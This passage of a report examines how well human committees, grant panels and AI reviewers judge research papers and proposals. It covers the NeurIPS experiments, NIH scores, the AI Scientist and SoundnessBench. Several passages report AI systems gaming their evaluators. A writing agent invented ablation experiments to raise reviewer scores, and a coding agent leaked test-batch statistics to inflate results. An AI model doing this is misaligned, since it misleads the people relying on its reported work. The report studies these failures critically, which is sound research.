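| The same figure if committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special recognition and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Choosing a research direction also means picking one or a few from many, so it is discouraging that the committees agreed so little even when they had the results.

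*How do authors’ perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors’ perceptions* surveyed people who submitted to NeurIPS 2021 and found that even co-authors, who know the work well, disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers roughly 30% of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of each score was personal opinion. They treated the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

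score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, *b*ⱼ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27. So after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

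Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later, since two committees can agree and both be wrong. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

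Reviewers had also said whether each paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers correlated only weakly with later citations (0.16). Their confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations (0.25), perhaps because clear papers are easier both to review and to cite.

The reviewers who answered the impact question had to guess what other researchers would find useful, which is also part of choosing a research direction. They were not good at this, even with the results in front of them. A reviewer can therefore judge a paper's soundness well and still have little idea how much it will matter.

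### Grant panels as forecasters

Funding agencies depend on experts' judgments of proposals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has panels of scientists score applications and converts the scores to percentiles. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 10th percentile is in the best tenth of those its panel considered. Unlike the reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiments, these panels know who is applying and what the applicants have done before.

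Evidence on how well grant panels predict success is mixed. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reviews several studies that found a weak relationship between panels' rankings and later publications or citations, and several that found none. The largest dataset covers more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and two analyses of it appear to contradict each other.

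*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, in the first analysis, grants whose scores were one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents. The analysis compared grants that the same panel had considered in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, previous grants and institutions. Panels therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' records.

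Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this range, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant with above-median citations was paired with one with below-median citations, the more cited grant had the better score 54% of the time, a form of pairwise accuracy. Even among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% had produced no cited work.

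The two findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, each extra percentile point went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so grants scored 5 averaged roughly 96 more citations than grants scored 15, a large difference when the median grant had about 128. But grants with the same score typically differed from one another by several hundred citations, which can easily obscure a difference of 96. An agency that funds thousands of grants can benefit from the average advantage, but a research group using the scores to choose between two proposals would do only slightly better than chance.

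The analyses also covered different ranges of scores. The first analysis included grants with scores worse than 20, some worse than 50, and it is easier to distinguish good applications from mediocre ones than from other good ones. Fang and colleagues found that scores of 2 or better were associated with more citations, but that scores between 3 and 20 predicted citations very weakly. The NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff within that range.

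### The projects that nobody funded

Both analyses followed only grants that the NIH had funded. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that studies limited in this way can't properly test whether panels predict success. They worked at the NIH centre that organises the panels, so they had an interest in the question, but their statistical point is sound.

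The correlation between scores and later results can shrink when only high scorers are included. Scores on a screening test for trainee pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with finishing flight school, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The test itself was no worse, but these applicants had such similar scores that other differences between them mattered more. The same problem affects comparisons among funded NIH grants. The NIH funded 17.4% of the 39,337 applications that Lindner and Nakamura examined, and 97% of the funded ones had scores of 30 or better. The problem also affects the NeurIPS citation figures, since accepted papers mostly have high scores.

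Funded applications with poor scores are also atypical. About 15% of awards went to applications that the NIH would not have funded on scores alone. Staff choose these because they see promise in them, and often negotiate changes before the work begins. If the projects then do well, the panel appears to have been wrong, even though staff chose the best of the low scorers and may have fixed the flaws the panel found.

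Extra funding for the NIH from a 2009 economic stimulus law gave researchers a partial way around this problem. The agency used the money to support projects beyond those in its regular budget. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, found that the regular projects, which were the NIH's first choices, produced more publications on average, with greater impact, than the additional ones. But observable features of the projects and teams explained most of the difference, so the agency may have been recognising strong teams as much as strong ideas.

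Another approach is to follow the applicants whom an agency turned down. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009) compared applicants by h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. In psychology, the 119 successful applicants averaged 3.1 after the decision and the 251 rejected ones averaged 2.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The best 119 of the rejected applicants averaged 3.5, but this comparison favours the rejected group because it leaves out its weaker members and keeps all the successful applicants. The best rejected applicants had also been ahead before the decision, by 4.1 to 3.6, so the panels had passed over some people with strong records. Because these figures describe people's careers, they can't show what would have happened to the rejected projects, which may never have gone ahead.

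### How knowing the result changes a judgment

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 articles about it. *Postdiction* describes a study of predictions that people made around the time of President Nixon's surprise visit to China. They later overestimated how well they had foreseen the restoration of relations between the two countries.

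Hindsight bias can appear in one form but not another. In an experiment in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the actual outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable after learning it than before.

Hindsight bias could make reviewers overconfident in their ability to choose research directions. Someone who reads that sorting addition problems by length raised a model's score by seven points may feel they would have expected this. If they feel that way about paper after paper, they may come to think they can predict experimental results well, even though they have never tried. They could test this by reading only the methods and writing down a prediction before they read the results.

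Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and their outcomes. Participants rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports a replication of this experiment.

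A reviewer may reasonably prefer the addition paper with the seven-point gap to the version with a half-point gap, because a larger effect may be more useful to readers. But the reviewer would be biased if they concluded from the half-point gap that the group had been foolish to run the experiment. Someone who learned to choose projects by reading papers this way would come to avoid the kinds of projects that were good bets but happened to fail. The experiments on medical decisions and political predictions didn't measure how strong either bias is among researchers reviewing papers.

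### Reviewing before the results are known

Some journals hide the results from reviewers so that they judge only the question and methods. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* announced a trial of this at the journal *BMC Psychology*. Authors finish the study but leave the results out of the version that reviewers first see. If the journal provisionally accepts the paper, reviewers may read the rest to check that the authors followed their methods. The process had proved workable and acceptable to authors and reviewers in a small earlier trial at a politics journal.

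Reviewers of a Registered Report assess the study's plan before the authors collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. Reviewers can also suggest improvements to the plan. In the addition study, they could have asked for a third copy of the model that practised a mixture of long and short problems at the end, to check whether recent practice explained the gain.

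This means reviewers judge the study before its results are known. It also leaves a record of what they thought beforehand and what happened later, including for studies that found nothing. But the authors have already chosen the question, and reviewers mainly decide whether the study would answer it. They don't have to judge whether it is the best of many questions the authors could study next.

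### The same people on both tasks

Few studies score the same people on finished papers and on untested ideas. Most of the evidence comes from comparing one group of reviewers with another, or average scores from one stage with those from the next. Such comparisons can show that judging ideas is harder, but not whether the people who judge papers best also judge ideas best. According to the acknowledgements in Si and colleagues' work, more than a dozen people reviewed in both rounds, but the analysis compares scores for each idea, not each reviewer's performance on the two tasks.

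A direct test would need many more judgments per person. Suppose each reviewer compares 50 pairs of finished papers and 50 pairs of proposals that someone later carries out. Luck alone would move each accuracy score by about seven percentage points. If reviewers' true accuracy typically differs by five points, only about a third of the variation in their scores would reflect skill. Even if the same people were best at both tasks, the correlation between their scores would be about 0.33, and it would take dozens of reviewers to distinguish that from zero. Carrying out the 100 proposals would also take more than 10,000 hours, at the 103 hours per project that Si and colleagues' researchers spent.

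## Where do AI scientist systems use automated reviewers to select work?

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, takes a machine-learning project from first idea to finished paper and then reviews the paper. Language models make choices at nearly every step. The developers have thoroughly tested only the Automated Reviewer, which scores finished papers, against human decisions. Other models, or the developers, choose which ideas and experiments go forward.

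*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the system. It starts from a template, which is working code for a small experiment that the system can modify. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) removed the templates and added a search through many versions of an experiment. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) covers both versions and tests a newer Automated Reviewer.

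| Stage | What the judge looks at | Judge | What happens to the losers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas, with a template | Interestingness, novelty and feasibility, each scored from 1 to 10 | The model that proposed the idea | Low scores have no apparent effect |
| Ideas, template-free | Quality, novelty and feasibility, without scores | The model that proposed the idea | The model revises the proposal |
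| Novelty check | Overlap with published papers | A language model with a search tool | The system discards them |
| Experiments, with a template | Whether the code runs | The computer | The system drops the idea after repeated failures |
| Experiments, template-free | Results and plots from different versions of an experiment | A language model | The system stops developing them |
| Writing | Clarity, figures and formatting | Language models, some of which can read images | The system rewrites the weak parts |
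| Finished paper | Soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality | The Automated Reviewer | They get a low score, which had no further effect in the published runs |

### Choosing ideas

In the template version, the model that proposes an idea is also the first to score it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to score its own ideas too highly. For example, one idea was to split a diffusion model, a kind of model that can generate images, into two branches, one for overall shapes and the other for fine detail. The model gave this idea 9 out of 10 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty. The Automated Reviewer later gave the finished paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection.

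These scores seem to make little difference. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, had the 2024 system do research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They found that it didn't use the scores in any later step. Only the novelty check affected which ideas went forward. For this check, the model searches a database of papers up to ten times, reads the abstracts and decides whether any paper overlaps too much with the idea.

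In Beel and colleagues' main experiment, the system labelled all 12 ideas as novel, even though this check should be fairly easy. They had supplied two of the ideas themselves and knew that neither was entirely new. Another was micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small groups of examples. They think the system relied too much on matching keywords. It did reject a few ideas in their earlier trials.

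Coding failures removed more ideas than the novelty check did. Lu and colleagues ran the system on diffusion models with four language models, starting from 204 ideas in total. The novelty check removed 41, and another 55 dropped out because the system couldn't get their experiments to work. Filtering out ideas the system can't implement favours those that are easy to code. Yamada and colleagues say the system's creative ideas are often too hard for it to implement correctly.

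The template-free version doesn't use the scores. The model writes a short proposal with a hypothesis, a set of experiments and a list of risks. It must search the literature at least once before it finishes, and it can revise the proposal over several rounds. The search and revision may improve each proposal, but they don't rank the proposals, so someone still has to decide which ones to carry out.

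Lu and colleagues designed a way for reviews to influence later ideas: the system can add each finished project and its review scores to an archive, which the model reads before it proposes the next idea. In their runs, though, they generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, so that they could carry out many projects at once. They noticed no drop in the papers' average review score. This suggests that the feedback did little to improve the choice of ideas, although such an informal comparison could miss a modest benefit. In the template-free version, the model sees its earlier proposals so that it can avoid repeating them, but not reviews of the resulting papers.

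### Choosing among experiments

The template-free version makes most of its automated choices while it runs experiments. It builds a tree in which each node is one version of the code with its results. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. Within a stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o picks promising nodes to develop further, based on their results, how the training went and how good the plots look. When the stage ends, a model picks one node as the starting point for the next stage, and the system abandons the other branches. In the runs that produced the workshop papers, a full search had 57 nodes, and each could run for up to an hour.

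If the system were working on the addition study, one node might sort the practice problems by number of digits and another by number of carries. The judge would have the results of both versions when choosing between them. It wouldn't assess whether the group should be studying addition at all, because every node in the tree belongs to the same idea.

Yamada and colleagues found that papers got higher review scores when the system could try more nodes in the last two stages, where they varied the number from 4 to 32. They used the same three ideas throughout, so better ideas can't explain the improvement. But a larger budget gives the system more results to write about as well as more versions to choose from. Measuring the judge's contribution would require comparing its picks with random ones on the same budget.

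### How accurate the Automated Reviewer is

The Automated Reviewer follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS. The 2026 version uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It writes five reviews of a paper, each with strengths, weaknesses, scores and a decision. The same model then acts as an area chair and combines them into a meta-review with a final decision. All five reviews come from the same model and the same prompt, so combining them evens out random variation but can't remove a bias they all share.

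Yamada and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a second set from 2025. The model may have seen the older decisions during training, but it couldn't have seen the 2025 ones, which came after its training data ended. For the human comparison, they used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and scoring the other committee against them. The table also includes the older automated reviewer that Lu and colleagues built on GPT-4o.

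| Judge | Papers | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate | Share of accepted papers it rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 2024 reviewer | ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 2026 reviewer, before the cutoff | ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 2026 reviewer, after the cutoff | ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the human committee, and its drop from 0.69 is small enough to be due to chance. But it accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, whereas the human committee tended to make the opposite mistake, rejecting about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted. Used as a selection filter, the Automated Reviewer would have accepted roughly two-thirds of the 2025 papers.

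A stricter prompt can change this balance. In a smaller test, Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject papers when it was unsure. The false-positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18, but the share of accepted papers that it rejected rose from 0.15 to 0.41. Balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models stricter instructions for judging proposals.

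The comparison with human reviewers is also inexact, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge. NeurIPS and ICLR received different papers. The accepted ICLR papers were final versions, while the rejected ones were the original submissions, so the Automated Reviewer may have succeeded partly by recognising which papers had been polished.

Scores can also change a lot when developers switch the reviewer to a different model. In 2024, the GPT-4o reviewer gave the system's 38 diffusion papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average score of 3.82 and a top score of 6. Lu and colleagues treated 6 as the cutoff for acceptance and announced that the system could write papers that met a top conference's standard, according to the reviewer's scores. In 2026, Yamada and colleagues reported scores from the o4-mini reviewer for 37 papers, apparently from the same run, with an average of 2.97 and a top score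 of 4.

All of these tests use finished papers. The Automated Reviewer reads the results before scoring a paper, so a research group can't infer from its accuracy how well the same model would judge a proposal. Si and colleagues' ranking method, for example, did much better on rewritten ICLR submissions than on new ideas. *SoundnessBench* tests models on proposals directly. Yamada and colleagues' validation also doesn't cover the model that chooses between nodes or the models that assess their own ideas.

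The validation used human submissions to ICLR, but the system uses the Automated Reviewer on papers it wrote itself, which can have problems that are rare in human submissions. In Beel and colleagues' test, the 2024 system produced seven papers. One compared a new method with a baseline that the system had never rerun, and another still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The reviewer recommended rejecting all seven, which was probably right, but it gave mostly general reasons, such as weak theory and the use of a single small dataset, and missed the most serious flaws. A reviewer that misses such flaws may be little help in finding the best paper in a weak batch.

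Beel and colleagues also gave the reviewer ten papers by people, and it rejected nine. The apparent conflict with the balanced accuracy of 0.65 probably comes from different ways of reading the reviewer's output. Lu and colleagues got 0.65 by ignoring the reviewer's own verdict and counting any score of 6 or more as an acceptance. When they used the verdict, the reviewer rejected 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted and 96% of those it had rejected. Beel and colleagues describe the output as an accept-or-reject recommendation, so they probably used the verdict. Anyone who follows the reviewer's recommendations could therefore lose most of the good papers.

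### The workshop submission

In 2025, the developers submitted three papers written by the template-free version to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which focuses on negative results. The organisers had agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The developers had decided in advance to withdraw all three.

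The accepted paper proposed a training penalty meant to help a neural network combine simple rules, and reported that the penalty didn't work. The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The developers reviewed all three papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

People did the selecting at every stage. The table shows how many candidates the system produced for each paper that the developers submitted.

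| Submitted paper | Ideas | Attempts at the experiment | Drafts of the paper | Above the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training penalty | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 | Yes |
| Mislabelled training data | 25, shared with the paper above | 6 | 7 | No |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | No |

The developers chose ideas that fitted the workshop's theme and that current models could carry out. They picked the pest idea from 136 candidates partly because it suited a dataset they had found. Next, they removed experiments whose code failed or didn't test the hypothesis, and then drafts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. The developers had to predict whether a model could carry out an idea. But the published criteria don't include how important the idea was or how likely it was to work, so the developers may not have relied much on research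 taste either.

Yamada and colleagues argue that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with many others, at a higher total cost. This is true, and it supports their claim that the system can write such a paper without anyone editing it. But the system would then have had to find the good paper among many more. With one attempt and one draft per idea, the 161 ideas could have led to up to 161 papers. The workshop experiment didn't test whether an automated judge could have picked out the right ones.

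The developers ran the Automated Reviewer on the three submissions. With its usual prompt, which sets the standards of a top conference, it rated all three below the acceptance threshold. When they adjusted the prompt for a workshop, only the paper that the human reviewers liked passed. This is encouraging, but a random choice of one paper from three would match the humans a third of the time. The Automated Reviewer was also choosing among finished papers that people had already screened. A better test would be to submit three of the 37 drafts chosen by the Automated Reviewer along with three chosen at random.

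Even the successful paper had a flaw that was hard to see without the code. The developers examined the program and found that about 57% of the test problems also appeared in the training data. They also write that the system lacks "taste", the ability to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a breakthrough. But according to Yamada and colleagues, the system once proposed an idea that machine-learning researchers later celebrated when a human team published work on it.

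### Judging ideas before and after experiments

Google's Co-Scientist, which helps scientists develop hypotheses, uses automated reviewers at the start of the research process. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a group of agents built on the Gemini models. One agent proposes hypotheses, and another, which the company calls a "virtual peer reviewer", checks them for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs, sometimes after a simulated debate. Another agent refines the top-ranked hypotheses, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*.

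The tournament uses Elo ratings, which were originally a way to rank chess players. In the standard version, a hypothesis rated *A* should beat one rated *B* with probability

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A hypothesis with a 200-point lead should therefore win about 76% of the time. After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one. If at most 32 points can change hands, the favourite in this example gains about 8 for a win but loses about 24 for a defeat. After enough comparisons, the ratings settle into a ranking, even though most hypotheses never face each other directly.

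Google Research says that Co-Scientist uses these ratings to improve itself. The ratings summarise the judging model's preferences. If the model tends to choose whichever hypothesis sounds more ambitious, more comparisons will produce a more precise ranking of how ambitious the hypotheses sound. A tournament reduces the effect of inconsistent judgments, much as five reviews do for the Automated Reviewer, but it can't show whether the preferred hypotheses are better. Scientists have to test some of the hypotheses to find that out, preferably including a few that the tournament ranked low.

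DeepScientist also has to judge ideas before testing them, but it can learn from the tests. According to Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, it treats discovery as Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing what to try when each test is expensive. In general, such a method predicts how well each untested option will do and how uncertain that prediction is. It tests one or more of the options, updates its predictions and chooses again. A common rule is to pick the option with the highest value of

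predicted result + *k* × uncertainty

where a larger *k* favours riskier choices. Suppose one idea has a predicted gain of 2 points with an uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted gain of 1 point with an uncertainty of 4. If *k* is 1, their totals are 3 and 5, so the rule chooses the second idea even though its predicted gain is smaller.

Miyai and colleagues report that DeepScientist generated about 5,000 distinct ideas, of which 21 led to real innovations. This rate, about one in 240, is weak evidence of how well the system chooses ideas, because it counts any untested idea as a failure. A fairer measure would compare the success rate of the ideas it tested with that of a random sample from the same 5,000.

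*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that tests its ideas before choosing one to write up. In each round, a coding agent tries every candidate idea and labels it good or bad, and another agent uses the successes and failures to propose better ideas for the next round. Once the system has enough good ideas, or runs out of rounds with at least one, a selector compares their results on the full benchmark and picks one for the paper. If no idea has worked by the last round, the system stops without writing a paper. The selector therefore judges ideas in retrospect, much as people would in Leike's plan to try many things and filter the findings, though the system still has to propose candidates worth trying.

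### Using reviews to train and revise

A system can also use a reviewer's scores to train the model that writes its papers, rather than to choose among finished papers. *CycleResearcher* (2024) trains a model to write papers, using a reviewer as the reward model. The reviewer's scores determine which papers the next round of training uses as good examples and which it uses as examples of what to avoid (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, *AppliedScientist*, 2026). But CycleResearcher doesn't run new experiments as it refines a paper, so the reviewer rewards descriptions of good research whether or not anyone could get the research to work.

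A model trained this way may learn to exploit the reviewer's quirks. To check for this, the CycleResearcher team trained a second reviewer on separate data and had it score the papers. Its average score was 5.29, which was 0.14 points below the original reviewer's, and it accepted 28.65% of the papers, which was 2.42 percentage points lower. The team took this as evidence that the model had learned real research skills. But two reviewers trained on similar peer reviews may share weaknesses. Miyai and colleagues later scored six of CycleResearcher's public papers with DeepReviewer, a different reviewer model, and got an average of 3.92. Some reviewers are harsher than others, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

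AppliedScientist uses a reviewer to improve existing papers. Vats and colleagues had the system revise 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected and five borderline acceptances, five times each. In each round, the system could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text, and a reviewer with no memory of earlier versions then judged the result. The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. Scores from a separate Stanford reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, also rose, from 5.50 to 6.15. Part of both gains may be luck, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. But papers improved much less when the system had only a fixed instruction to review its own work.

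The revisions mostly fixed problems in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing. The system resolved 128 of 150 such weaknesses, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the ideas themselves. This is partly because Vats and colleagues told the system to keep each paper's central contribution and to leave a criticism unresolved if answering it would require a different project. The limitation still matters in practice, because when they had a model classify the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers, 52% of the rejections involved a problem with the idea, alone or with problems in execution.

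Most of the remaining criticisms of ideas seem to have been fair. Of the 17 still in the final reviews, 14 cited specific earlier papers. Vats and colleagues looked up all 23 cited papers and found that they existed and supported the criticisms. If those papers were already out, a reviewer with a good search tool could have raised many of these objections before the authors ran any experiments.

### When the highest score isn't the best paper

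Miyai and colleagues built Jr. AI Scientist, a system that tries to improve on a published paper using the paper's text and code. They tried about ten ideas for each of three published papers. They rejected some by hand, and others failed to beat the original method, which left one successful idea per paper. The system then wrote 18 papers, six for each original, and one of the researchers picked the best paper from each set of six after checking the text, code and results.

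DeepReviewer's scores averaged 5.30 across all 18 papers and 5.75 across the three that the researchers chose, so the scores roughly agreed with the researchers' choices. But in one case, the researchers chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and unsupported claims.

Reviews can also encourage a system to invent results. Jr. AI Scientist revises its drafts using comments from AI reviewers. When a reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, which test a method with parts removed or changed, the writing agent often invented some, and the draft then got a higher score. Telling the agent not to invent results didn't solve the problem. Giving it the real results in a clear, structured form helped more, but in the papers they selected, the researchers still found descriptions of experiments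 that were never run, which a reviewer can't detect by reading only the paper.

Selecting by experimental results can go wrong too. One of the three original papers was about recognising images that don't belong to any of a set of known categories. When the coding agent tried to improve the method, it often adjusted the scores for each batch of images using statistics from that batch. But the standard test puts images from known categories and other images in separate batches, so the adjustment gave away information about which kind each batch contained. Test scores went up even though the method was no better at recognising the images. Miyai and colleagues say an expert would spot this mistake immediately, but a selector that compared only test scores would have preferred the faulty version.

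## Can models judge a proposal when the results are removed?

Removing the results and conclusions from a finished paper leaves something close to the proposal its authors might have written before they began. The paper's reviews can then serve as a rough answer key. Ho and colleagues built *SoundnessBench* this way.

A model can do badly on such a test for three reasons. The proposal may not contain enough information for anyone to judge it. The model may rank proposals fairly well but pass too many of them. Or the model and the people who supplied the labels may disagree about what makes research good. A group that wants to use a model to select proposals needs to know which of these is the problem, because raising the cutoff will help if the model is too lenient, but not if the proposals lack the necessary information.

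### Turning papers back into proposals

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely about soundness, which ICLR reviewers score from 1 to 4. They labelled a paper strong if its average soundness score was 3 or more and weak if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. After further checks, 641 strong papers and 458 weak ones remained.

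Ho and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper. They told it to stay close to the original wording and to leave out numbers, outcomes and phrases such as "we show". Other models then split each extract into single claims and looked for passages in the paper that supported them. The researchers discarded an extract if the paper supported fewer than 70% of its claims.

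One weak proposal was to use the absolute value function in a neural network, to try to preserve information from negative inputs that the usual function discards. All three experiments used the same small set of handwritten digits, and one relied on judging the quality of generated images by eye. The reviewers gave the paper an average soundness score of 1.0. A reader can see why without knowing the results, because such narrow tests couldn't have shown much either way.

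Some hindsight remains after the results are removed. Authors describe the experiments they ended up running, which may include ones they added because the first ones worked, so a longer plan can be a sign of success. Ho and colleagues classified the proposals by length alone, with a cutoff halfway between the average lengths of the strong and weak ones. This rule rejected 58.5% of the weak proposals and passed 63.3% of the strong ones, a balanced accuracy of 61%. The 12 language models they tested averaged 59%, though the length rule had a small advantage because they set its cutoff using the benchmark's own labels.

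### A lenient threshold

With the standard prompt, nine of the 12 models passed more than 70% of the weak proposals. Telling the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong barely changed their average balanced accuracy, but the effect varied widely between models.

| Model | Weak and strong proposals passed, standard prompt | Balanced accuracy | Weak and strong proposals passed, strict prompt | Balanced accuracy |
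| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 98%, 99% | 51% | 61%, 76% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80%, 98% | 59% | 24%, 60% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72%, 97% | 63% | 28%, 66% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35%, 75% | 70% | 0%, 0% | 50% |
| Average of all 12 | 74%, 92% | 59% | 20%, 36% | 58% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were too lenient with the standard prompt, and the strict prompt helped them. GPT-5.4 was already fairly strict, and the strict prompt made it reject everything. So a group can't expect one strict prompt to suit every model, and would have to test several prompts on proposals whose quality it already knows.

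Balanced accuracy also understates what a lenient model can tell apart. A model that passes nearly everything will score close to 50% even if it has a clear sense of which proposals are better. A standard calculation from the psychology of perception gives a rough correction. Suppose a model forms an impression of each proposal, these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for weak proposals and a higher one for strong proposals, and the model passes everything above some cutoff. The distance between the two curves is then

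*d* = *z*(share of strong proposals passed) − *z*(share of weak proposals passed)

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard prompt, *d* is 1.91 − 0.58, or 1.33. If the model compared one strong and one weak proposal, it would then prefer the strong one about 83% of the time. The strict prompt gives a *d* of 1.01, which corresponds to 76%.

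These are estimates, since Ho and colleagues didn't ask the models to compare pairs. The two prompts would also have given the same estimate if they had changed only the cutoff. The estimates are still much better than the false-positive rates suggest. They also fit with the results of Si and colleagues, whose ranking method was well above chance at picking the accepted paper from pairs of rewritten ICLR submissions. A group that only needs the best ten of 100 proposals may do better by having a model compare them than by asking it for a yes or no on each.

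The models' written explanations also suggest that leniency is part of the problem. One weak proposal was for a speech-processing method that trains on sound and video but runs on only one of them. This was supposed to save computing power, but the plan didn't include measuring how much computing power the method used. GPT-5.4 pointed this out and passed the proposal anyway, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the experiments might already cover it. Ho and colleagues think models may take "strong" to mean only that a plan has no fundamental flaw. Their standard prompt may encourage this, because it lists "fundamental flaws" as a mark of a weak proposal and gives no instructions for a plan with one serious but fixable problem.

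The models' judgments do depend on a proposal's content. Ho and colleagues took 100 strong proposals and replaced the datasets and measures of success with ones from an unrelated field, which is like scoring the models in the addition study on image quality. GPT-5.4 passed 77 of the originals but only one of the altered versions. However, the flaws in real weak proposals are usually subtler than these mismatches.

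Ho and colleagues tested whether the leniency comes from training models to be agreeable by comparing a Qwen3.5 model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. It rejected 19.0% of the weak proposals before this training and 19.2% after, so in this case the leniency was already there. Larger models from the same family weren't reliably better critics. From the smallest version to one more than ten times its size, the share of strong proposals passed rose from 71.8% to 92.8%, but the share of weak ones rejected fell from 31.0% to 19.2%.

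### How much experts can see without the results

The ICLR reviewers had read full papers, so the answer key may reward models for guessing results they couldn't see. This is why Ho and colleagues also asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals. Each proposal went to one researcher, who saw the same hypothesis and plan as the models. The percentages Ho and colleagues report for these proposals imply the following counts.

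| | Expert called the plan sound | Expert called the plan unsound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers rated the paper strong | 69 | 50 | 119 |
| Reviewers rated the paper weak | 17 | 191 | 208 |

The experts therefore agreed with the reviewers on 260 proposals, or 80%. If the two sets of verdicts had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 56% of the time, because both groups rejected most of these papers. So a good deal of a paper's soundness is visible in the plan. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary proposals, since Ho and colleagues had removed the borderline papers and those on which reviewers disagreed. But the 80% may also understate how much can be judged from the text, because a panel of experts might catch things that one person misses.

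Most disagreements were about papers that the reviewers had liked. Good results may have reassured the reviewers about plans that looked doubtful without them. The extract may also have left out details that answered the experts' concerns, or the experts may have applied a higher standard. The counts can't separate these possibilities.

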